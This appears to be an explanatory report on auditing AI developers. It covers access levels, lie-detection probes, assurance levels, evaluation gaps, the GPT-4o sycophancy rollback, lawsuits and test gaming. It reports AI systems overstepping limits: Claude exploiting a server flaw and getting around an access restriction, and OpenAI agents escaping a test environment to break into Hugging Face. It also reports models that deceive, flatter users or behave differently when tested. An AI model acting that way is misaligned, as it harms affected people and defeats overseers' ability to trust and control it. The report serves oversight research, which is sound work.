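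The result for the API would still be worth publishing. A bank or newspaper that builds its own chatbot on Claude uses the API, so its customers may get answers without the safeguards on Anthropic's website. The auditor's only mistake would be to report a test of the API as a test of the website, or the reverse.

A chatbot's behavior on its website can also come to differ from its behavior through the API. In NPR's test of five chatbots, Claude was one of four that suggested candidates after first declining to. Anthropic said it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its answers to people who ask for voting advice. An auditor who tested through the API would probably see no change.

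### Models that customers never use

A developer may use a new model inside the company for months before selling it, often giving it access to internal systems that no customer has. An auditor who starts work when the product is released will miss all of this internal use.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several actions Claude should not have taken during tests and in use by the company's staff. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases had minimal real-world impact. An auditor of the public chatbot would have had no reason to look for them.

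Safeguards can also differ between groups of users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for about 11 months of work by its contractors. The figures come from the company's own risk report. They don't show how many of the 133 million chats involved biology, which may be very few. But someone testing the public product for weapons advice throughout those 11 months could have found the filters working every time.

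### What each kind of access can show

Researchers call access to a model "black-box" if the auditor sees only its outputs, "white-box" if the auditor can inspect everything inside it, and "grey-box" if the access falls in between. Auditors may also ask for material outside the model, such as meeting minutes.

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
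| Outputs only | How often the product answers test questions correctly | Why it fails, and whether customers get the same version |
| A version without safeguards | Roughly how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed | How often the safeguards fail |
| Model internals | Whether there are signs of lying or of deliberately poor performance in a test | Whether the same signs appear in other situations |
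| Training and computing records | Whether known training runs match what the company has disclosed | Whether the records are complete |
| Internal documents | What the company planned and approved | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | What staff don't know or won't say |

Without seeing the model's weights, a bank's auditor can check whether the bank's chatbot quotes the right price. But if the supplier has assured the bank that the model never learned from customers' conversations, the auditor would have to see the supplier's training records, because the chatbot's answers couldn't prove this even if none showed signs of those conversations.

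Documents are often the easiest thing for a company to hand over. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, warns that documents show a system's intended design, which may differ from what is running. An outside assessor who wants to repeat a developer's tests may need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. The forum admits that this is often difficult to arrange.

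### Trading access for data and computing power

Auditors usually ask for more access than developers offer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many examples it had, and its size, which stands for the auditor's computing power.

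A neural network passes information through a series of layers to produce its answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe had only the answer. Higher levels added the model's confidence, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the answer. The researchers ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which is close to what a New York hiring auditor calculates. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. Increasing the number of questions from four to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. An error of 0.05 would mean reporting a gap of 15 percentage points when the real one is 10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes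 sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. For example, an auditor might ask a bank's chatbot which loan it would suggest to a woman, and the bank might secretly send back its suggestion for a man with similar finances. Goyal and colleagues simulated such substitutions with 1,500 small models that gave yes-or-no answers. They scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.9 means the probe has a 90% chance of rating a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

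A probe given only the answers scored 0.5, regardless of the number of questions. With full access, the score rose to about 0.69, averaged across all data amounts and probe sizes. The hidden layer nearest the question was especially useful, probably because it retains the most information about what the model was actually asked. Using more than about 100 questions per model added little, and a larger probe rarely helped. An auditor who can run a copy of the model independently doesn't need to detect this trick, but still has to confirm that customers are using the same model.

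The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the main test, a model had instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive a user who asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. These are the average scores:

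| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer and 100 conversations worked slightly better than no hidden layers and 3,000 conversations. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Results varied by model, and for Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers.

The scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user seems dangerous. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the score was close to 0.5 on two of the models. More data often made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. Real auditors face a harder task, because they can't get 3,000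 labelled examples of a kind of lie that hasn't been noticed yet.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 replies, it would correctly flag 90 lies and wrongly flag 4,995 honest replies. The auditor would have about 5,000 replies to read instead of 100,000, but couldn't treat a flag as proof of a lie.

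Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers could sometimes bargain over access. A developer that won't reveal its model's hidden layers could let a fairness auditor ask more questions instead, and the audit would lose little. An auditor who suspects cheating should refuse that offer. Both results come from small artificial models with five inputs, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial chatbot. The general point probably will, and it suggests that a law requiring "white-box access" for every AI audit would require more access than some audits need and achieve little in others.

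### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor saw and how much the auditor took on trust. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor assumes | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system: its outputs, its filters switched on and off, and some internal information | Most of the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
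| AAL-2, moderate | Several months: some model internals, safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years: all models and training data, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
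| AAL-4, very high | Continuous: tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the first AAL-1 audits include one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

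At AAL-1, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles an accountant's limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call such work an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its procedure for releasing the model. Neither level would reliably catch a company determined to deceive.

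The scale combines how sure the auditor is with how much of the company the auditor examined, and readers may want to keep these separate. An auditor who spent two years with full access to a single model would know that model extremely well but might know nothing about the company's other models, and no level on the scale describes that audit properly. A report that gives a level should therefore also list the models and departments the auditor examined.

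Real investigations can fall well short of AAL-2. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

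### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about losing trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone who can only send questions to a model may be able to extract some of its training data, work out facts about its design, or train a cheaper copy on its answers. Stolen weights would be much worse, because the company could not get them back. Detailed descriptions of a model's safeguards could also help people defeat them.

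The Frontier Model Forum argues that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need, and should prove that they can protect it. This is sensible for weights and for research on dangerous pathogens, but less convincing as a general rule if the developer decides what the minimum is, since an auditor often can't tell which records are important before seeing them. Some limits are outside the developer's control. Privacy law may prevent it from sharing customers' conversations, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain technical details.

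Other industries have found ways to share confidential information with outsiders. Davis and colleagues point to a joint inspection programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access to the systems they audit. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see the other company's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. Auditors could work in the developer's offices or on monitored laptops, face penalties for leaks, and take disputes over access to an independent mediator.

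One technical remedy is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where an auditor can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Keeping the tests secret matters because a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

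None of this requires a developer to send its weights to an auditor. Reading release records on site or interviewing ten engineers puts far less at risk than copying a model, so the value of the weights doesn't justify also refusing those requests.

### When a company refuses

The international standard ISA 705 sets out how financial auditors respond when a client withholds evidence. Suppose the bank won't let its auditor see the files for $30 million of loans at one branch. With materiality at $10 million, errors in those loans could matter, but they would not undermine the accounts as a whole. The auditor would give a qualified opinion, approving the accounts except for the possible effect of those loans. If the bank withheld the files for all $8 billion of its loans, the auditor would have to resign or decline to give an opinion (a disclaimer).

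The SEC generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts with either kind of opinion, so a bank that refuses the auditor gets into trouble with the regulator.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite the auditing standard ISA 705 as a precedent. Accountants don't go that far. A refusal may make an accountant more suspicious of fraud, but a disclaimer of opinion means only that the auditor can't tell whether the accounts are right. The accountants' approach seems better for AI too, because developers sometimes have legitimate reasons to refuse, and readers who know about a refusal can draw their own inferences.

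Readers of outside AI assessments often don't find out what the evaluators were able to examine. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers' reports on new models sometimes did not name the evaluators or explain their methods, and the contracts were usually confidential. A reader who learns that outside experts "found no serious risks" may be unable to tell whether the experts looked for a risk and didn't find it or never got permission to look.

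Some assessors disclose their limits. METR's own report, for example, describes the restrictions at OpenAI, and Goyal and colleagues base their account on it. Proposed "audit cards" would record the kind of access assessors had for each assessment. But AI assessors have no agreed rule for when missing evidence should change their conclusion or keep them from reaching one.

A developer can also keep a refusal out of the audit report by limiting the scope before the audit begins. If it doesn't want outsiders to test its internal models, it can hire an auditor for the public product only. California's AB 1405 would not require the auditor to disclose this refusal, because it covers only gaps within the audit's scope. A listed bank can't avoid a qualified opinion by agreeing with its auditor to leave out the loans, because the law requires an audit of its complete accounts.

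The level of assurance offers another way out. A developer that refuses the documents needed for AAL-2 might settle for a favourable report at AAL-1. Accountants who can't get enough evidence may not make the equivalent switch to limited assurance. If AI auditors adopted the same rule, a report on a developer that refused access to its internal models might read:

> In our opinion, the company followed its published testing procedure in all material respects, except that we cannot give an opinion on the four models used only by its own staff. We asked to examine them and the company refused.

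## Which harms are left out, and whether audits should cover them

Companies' refusal to give auditors access explains only some of the gaps in AI audits. For many harms, the company never ran a test, so it has no results to withhold. Two research teams have counted what developers and outsiders test for, and both found large gaps, though the gaps differed.

### Social impacts in developers' reports

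AI developers usually publish a report when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 of these release reports and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, such as academic papers and public rankings. Sixteen volunteers scored the detail given on seven social impacts, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough to understand how the test worked. When two of them scored the same item independently, they agreed exactly 85% of the time.

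| Social impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Cost of building and running the model | 54% | 164 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |

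An outside study of several models counts more than once in the last column.

Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 for detail and outside studies averaged 2.64, but the way the outside studies were selected favored them. Reuel and colleagues searched for work on each impact, so a paper about bias got a score for bias but no zero for leaving out energy use, while a release report got a score for all seven impacts. However, at least half of the release reports had nothing on any given impact, which the search method can't explain. Google's reports averaged 1.30 and OpenAI's 0.74, while xAI's three models scored zero on all seven.

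Some of these gaps exist because nobody has a good method for measuring the harm. Reuel and colleagues put privacy and the treatment of moderators in this group. But developers used to report energy use, so the lack of a metric is a weak reason for auditors to leave it out. Meta's reports averaged 2.75 out of 3 on energy, though reporting across the industry became much less detailed after the third quarter of 2023. One of the ten people the researchers interviewed at AI developers said companies left the environment out because it had become "a touchy subject".

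Outsiders can't fill every gap either. Anyone can test a chatbot for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how many people it hired to label violent images and what it paid them.

The seven impacts also cover only what researchers can examine in a model before anyone builds a product with it. Reuel and colleagues left out wider effects on people and society, such as inequality and loss of trust. If customers came to depend on the loan chatbot and stopped comparing lenders, the table would not show that harm, even as a gap. The scores measure how detailed a description is, so a bad test described thoroughly gets a 3.

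### What benchmark questions test

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a voluntary 2025 code of practice describes how they can do it. The code names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how much popular benchmarks reveal about these risks. The researchers took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which appear in leading developers' public documents, and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort them using the code's lists of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies. They checked the model's work against 597 questions that experts had sorted by hand. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies,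 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

More than half of the questions tested whether a model makes things up, and about 56,000 tested for bias. Only 31 tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks, 17 tested knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, and five tested the ability to act independently. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, automate AI research, or collude with other AI systems.

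The researchers then decided which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each of the four risks, since the code doesn't say.

| Risk in the code | Share of questions counted as relevant | What most of those questions test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Made-up facts and bias |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 1.7% | Tendencies to do harm or help break the law |
| Cyberattacks | 0.8% | Tendency to help break the law |
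| Loss of control | 0.4% | Knowledge of ethical theories, from philosophy exams |

The 88.2% greatly overstates how much testing there is for manipulation, since only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate or deceive anyone. Prandi and colleagues count most of the others because they treat made-up facts as a component of manipulation, and a wrong answer in a history exam as a made-up fact. A model could answer every history question correctly and still be very good at manipulating people.

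The tiny numbers for the other risks probably exaggerate the gap. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, confidential tests by outside evaluators, and SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that their own survey found OpenAI and Anthropic using. Their study measures what a few popular public benchmarks cover, which is less than what developers test.

Bias is the second most common subject of benchmark questions in one study, yet the other found that two-thirds of release reports don't mention a test for it. Both can be right because a single benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the bias questions, so a developer that doesn't run it has nothing to report.

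In a newer project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) selected 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks to fit the code and tested 18 models. The questions cover all four risks, so relevant questions do exist even for loss of control, though coverage is still uneven. The researchers also reworded each question several ways and placed it in simulated conversations and documents. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst result on each question instead of the average. They warn that the scores do not measure legal compliance.

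### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model with a harmful trait that no release test measured. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

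OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened. The company had several kinds of evidence before the release:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality, generally looked good.
- A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and with questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI reports no failures.
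- Some of the experts who chatted with the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It weighed experts' unease about a model update against good test results, released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor test for sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also started rewarding the model in training for answers that got a thumbs-up, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' approval therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy and also helped the update pass review.

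OpenAI already had a criterion in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but neither had led to a test that could stop a release. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its release procedure would probably have found that it had, whereas one who used the Model Spec as criteria would have asked for the sycophancy results and learned that there were none. An auditor could also check OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement", which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts with the missing test.

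After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. It planned to offer volunteers an early trial and to announce even subtle updates. An audit could check whether the company has done these things.

### What the state lawsuits allege

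OpenAI's admission concerns one update, which the company began to withdraw after four days. US states allege much more in lawsuits they filed in 2026, and OpenAI can contest those allegations in court.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got children addicted. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), at least eight more states sued in October. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public into thinking it tests ChatGPT's safety adequately. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving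 them.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. A private lawsuit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), makes a similar claim. Both concern the model's original launch in 2024, not the April 2025 update.

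OpenAI has said that the 2025 update was sycophantic and that it had no release test for sycophancy. Its account of four days in April does not settle whether ChatGPT caused any death or whether the company knowingly deceived anyone, which are questions for the courts.

### The case for leaving social harms out

An auditor in April 2025 could have defended leaving flattery out of scope. Accountants insist on suitable criteria so that competent auditors reach similar opinions, and nobody has agreed on such criteria for many social harms, such as flattery, dependence or damage to public debate. If the auditor gives an opinion on these harms anyway, readers will trust it as much as an opinion on interest rates, even though it may be little more than one person's view. The auditor should therefore exclude these harms and say so.

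Vadlamani and colleagues accept part of this argument. They hold that an audit needs a quantifiable specification, and they complain that much safety research still assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

One objection is that auditors already give opinions on matters of judgement. A bank's auditor, for example, has to decide whether the bank's estimate of future loan losses is reasonable. People with a written marking scheme can also agree about harmful chatbot answers. Emmerson and colleagues compared human and AI graders and found agreement of around 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

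A defender of narrow audits would reply that accounting rules restrict how a bank estimates its losses, and that the auditor eventually learns whether the estimate was right because borrowers either repay or default. The graders marked single answers, which is much easier than judging whether a chatbot makes people dependent over several months. This reply seems right about dependence, but it is weaker for flattery, which often shows up in a single answer.

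Where criteria are missing, it is also possible to write them. Suppose the loan chatbot is supposed to warn customers when a loan looks too large for their income. An auditor writes 500 pairs of conversations that are identical except that the customer in the second version says "I'm sure I can afford this". The chatbot gives the warning in 480 of the neutral conversations (96%) and 410 of the confident ones (82%). If the bank's criteria allow a drop of at most two percentage points, the chatbot fails with a drop of 14.

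To check for a harm such as sycophancy, an auditor needs a test and a pass mark. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* mentions an analysis in which ChatGPT told people "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio wouldn't work as a test, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions. In a letter to 13 AI companies, published by the Iowa Attorney General, a group of attorneys general described sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, but an auditor would still need a way to measure it and a threshold for failure. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest borrowing from fields such as environmental and financial law, which have written specifications for their own purposes.

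Any such criterion, like the bank's possible definition of "undue pressure", captures only a small part of the harm, as the defender can point out. But a check on quoted prices also captures only a small part of treating customers fairly. The auditor can deal with this by naming the criterion after what it measures. Two auditors could check the claim "The chatbot keeps its warning when customers sound confident", but they could not check "The chatbot is not sycophantic".

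A correct but narrow audit opinion can mislead people, as can an opinion without criteria. Emmerson and colleagues built their dashboard partly to show the limits of its scores, and asked 21 people to try it. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent. The sample was small and people were rating their own understanding, but the result fits the expectation gap that accountants have known about for decades. If an auditor had approved GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 against criteria for malicious use and factual accuracy, the opinion might have been entirely correct, but many people would still have taken it to mean that ChatGPT was safe to confide in.

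Widening the opinion would only make that misunderstanding worse, the defender would say. But the auditor has another option, which is to keep the opinion narrow and report other facts separately:

> In 500 pairs of conversations, the chatbot gave 70 fewer warnings about affordability when the customer sounded confident. We had no agreed criterion for this and give no opinion on it.

Auditors could test for harms outside an audit's scope and report the findings in a paragraph without a conclusion, as accountants already do in agreed-upon procedures. The extra tests would cost money, and some readers would mistake the paragraph for a verdict, but it would still tell customers more than a list of exclusions.

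### The case for a broad scope

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing AI, for example to carry out cyberattacks;
- AI behaving in ways its developer didn't intend, including ordinary errors that hurt someone;
- theft of models or of users' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or chatbots that facilitate self-harm.

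Much of this list falls outside the catastrophic risks that Illinois auditors will look at. The GPT-4o update would come under the second item and perhaps the fourth.

For each kind of risk, the auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. These sources cover some risks much better than others. An auditor of information security has established standards to work from, while an auditor looking at addiction to chatbots may have only the company's policy, if it has one. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define criteria themselves, which solves the problem for one audit, but the next auditor might define them differently.

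In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American group that campaigns on digital rights, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The centre gives New York's hiring law as an example of a scope that was apparently too narrow to change much.

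These warnings are mostly arguments against narrow audits, but broad audits also risk protecting companies. If a developer had a favourable audit opinion on "emergent social phenomena", its lawyers could show it to a jury in a case about self-harm, where an opinion on cybersecurity would not help them. A broad opinion based on weak criteria could therefore leave an injured person worse off than no opinion at all.

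### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU already requires audits with a very broad scope, though for social networks, online shops and search engines. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their "systemic risks" every year, including harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health, children and people's mental well-being. They must respond with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and must pay an independent auditor to check every year whether they have met their duties. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance.

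The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors can easily check some duties, such as publishing a transparency report on time. They have a much harder time being reasonably sure that a platform's measures to protect teenagers' mental health are "effective" when the Act doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. The audit rules have each platform give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, so companies influence the criteria much as they do in Illinois. On systemic risk, auditors largely examined whether the platform had a sensible, documented process for assessing its risks. This kind of process assurance provides little information about how many teenagers were harmed.

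The overall opinions are also not very informative, because under the rules one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that left a figure out of a transparency report can get the same overall result as one that ignored self-harm, so readers have to read the separate conclusions to tell them apart.

Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The Act allows this if the auditor explains why, and a firm may understandably not want to contradict a regulator. But readers therefore learned less about the issues that most concerned the Commission.

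The Commission has found the specific duties easier to enforce as well. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. Its case against TikTok over addictive design had only reached preliminary findings by February 2026. The Commission's view was that TikTok had not properly assessed the effects of features such as endless scrolling, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children were on the app at night and how often people opened it.

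TikTok could still contest those findings, and an auditor who gives no conclusion can't be wrong, so the findings don't prove that an auditor missed something. But they suggest how someone could write criteria for addiction. For example, an AI developer's logs would show how many teenagers talk to its chatbot for an hour after midnight. An auditor could report that number and whether it rose after an update, though somebody would still have to decide what number is too high.

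The European audits have probably been worthwhile, because platforms now have to publish risk assessments that researchers and journalists can criticise. The audits have not yet shown that an auditor can give a reliable opinion on whether a platform harms elections or mental health.

### Harms that suit other institutions

Some people would leave the social harms that are hardest to audit to courts, regulators, accident investigators and journalists, all of whom can act without the suitable criteria an auditor needs.

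After lawyers obtain internal documents, a court can decide whether a company treated one person reasonably and can award compensation. It hears only the cases that someone brings, usually years later. The results can still be large. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every US state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune.

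Investigators start from an accident and work backwards, so they don't have to guess in advance what might go wrong. They could find that pilots' confusion from several alarms mattered in the 737 MAX crashes without needing it listed as a criterion first. Journalists and campaign groups can test a public product without the company's permission. In October 2026, the watchdog Common Sense Media reported that some protections in OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT did not work as intended. But such groups rarely see a company's logs, so they can show that a failure happens but not how often.

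None of them would have been quick enough for the GPT-4o update, and neither would an annual auditor. OpenAI noticed the problem within three days through its own monitoring and users' reactions.

At the bank with the loan chatbot, a financial regulator could follow borrowers for the 24 months the auditor didn't have and find out how many defaulted. For a careless reply to one customer in despair, an investigation also works better than a random sample of 2,000 conversations. The auditor can make both possible by checking that the bank keeps its conversation logs, records complaints and passes serious ones to the regulator. If the bank deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody will be able to find out later what the chatbot told that customer. Two auditors would easily agree on whether the bank does this.

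## How incentives change what an audit measures

Companies react to audits, and their reactions change what the audits measure. For example, a bank that deletes its chatbot's logs after 30 days may want to save on storage, but it may also know that auditors can't examine deleted conversations. When a good score brings a reward, people work to raise the score, and it may stop tracking what it was meant to measure. The company also influences the audit's scope, because it usually chooses and pays the auditor.

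### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social statistics in 1976, and added that the pressure also damages the activity itself. One of his examples was the share of crimes that the police solve. Detectives could raise it by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to other unsolved burglaries, so a burglar could benefit from having many crimes to confess.

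A proxy can fail when nobody is trying to beat it, as surrogate endpoints have in medicine. Incentives add some further ways to fail. Suppose the bank must show that at least 95% of its chatbot's price quotes are correct. It could make the chatbot more accurate, or it could do one of the following:

- Optimise the metric. The bank tells the chatbot to reply "please see our price list" to any difficult question. Wrong quotes become rarer both in the test and in real use, but customers with complicated questions get no help.
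- Prepare only for the test. The bank learns the auditor's 500 questions and writes the answers into the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot scores 99% in the test and 85% with customers.
- Choose a lenient auditor. The bank leaves the chatbot alone and hires a firm that accepts "about 6%" as a correct quote for a rate of 6.9%.

An auditor who compared test results with real conversations would catch the bank preparing for the test, but not the chatbot avoiding difficult questions. To find that problem, the auditor would need another metric, such as the share of questions answered. It would take a second auditor to detect that the first was lenient.

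### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. In the laboratory test, the car's wheels turned on rollers at a published schedule of speeds and nobody moved the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind.

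By accountants' standards, the emissions test had good criteria. Every step was fixed in advance, so any laboratory could repeat it and get much the same result, but software could also recognise the sequence. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for over a year, then admitted in September 2015 that it had used software that detected the test.

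Carmakers could also prepare for tests legally. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new cars in Europe emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Carmakers had got better at using the freedom the rules gave them, for example in how they prepared the test car. The EU added road tests for nitrogen oxides and some other pollutants in 2017.

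Language models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Searching for a model that passes

A developer that tries often enough can pass a fairness test without cheating or improving anything. Training a model involves random choices, so two versions trained on the same data can be equally accurate but differ in how they treat women. A developer can train many versions and submit the one with the best fairness score. Black, Gillis and Hall's 2024 paper "D-hacking" names this practice after "p-hacking", in which researchers rerun an analysis until it gives a publishable result.

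Suppose every version of a hiring tool would in the long run select 40% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. The vendor tests each version on 400 men and 400 women. By luck alone, any one version has about a 25% chance of scoring 0.8 or more. If the vendor tries ten versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is about 94%. If the vendor reuses the same applicants, the chance will be lower because the versions' results will tend to be high or low together. An auditor who tested the winning version on 800 new applicants would have a 75% chance of finding a ratio below 0.8.

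Searching for a fairer version of a system is often a good idea, because some versions are fairer than others and American discrimination law gives employers a reason to look for them. It is a mistake, however, to grade the chosen version on the same data used to choose it. An auditor can avoid this by using new data and asking how many versions the vendor tried. New York's hiring law does not require anyone to disclose that number.

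### Can perplexity measure what a model can do?

AI developers are now arguing about a metric that nobody has to meet yet, so this is a good time to look for its weaknesses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of their models' progress. He also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

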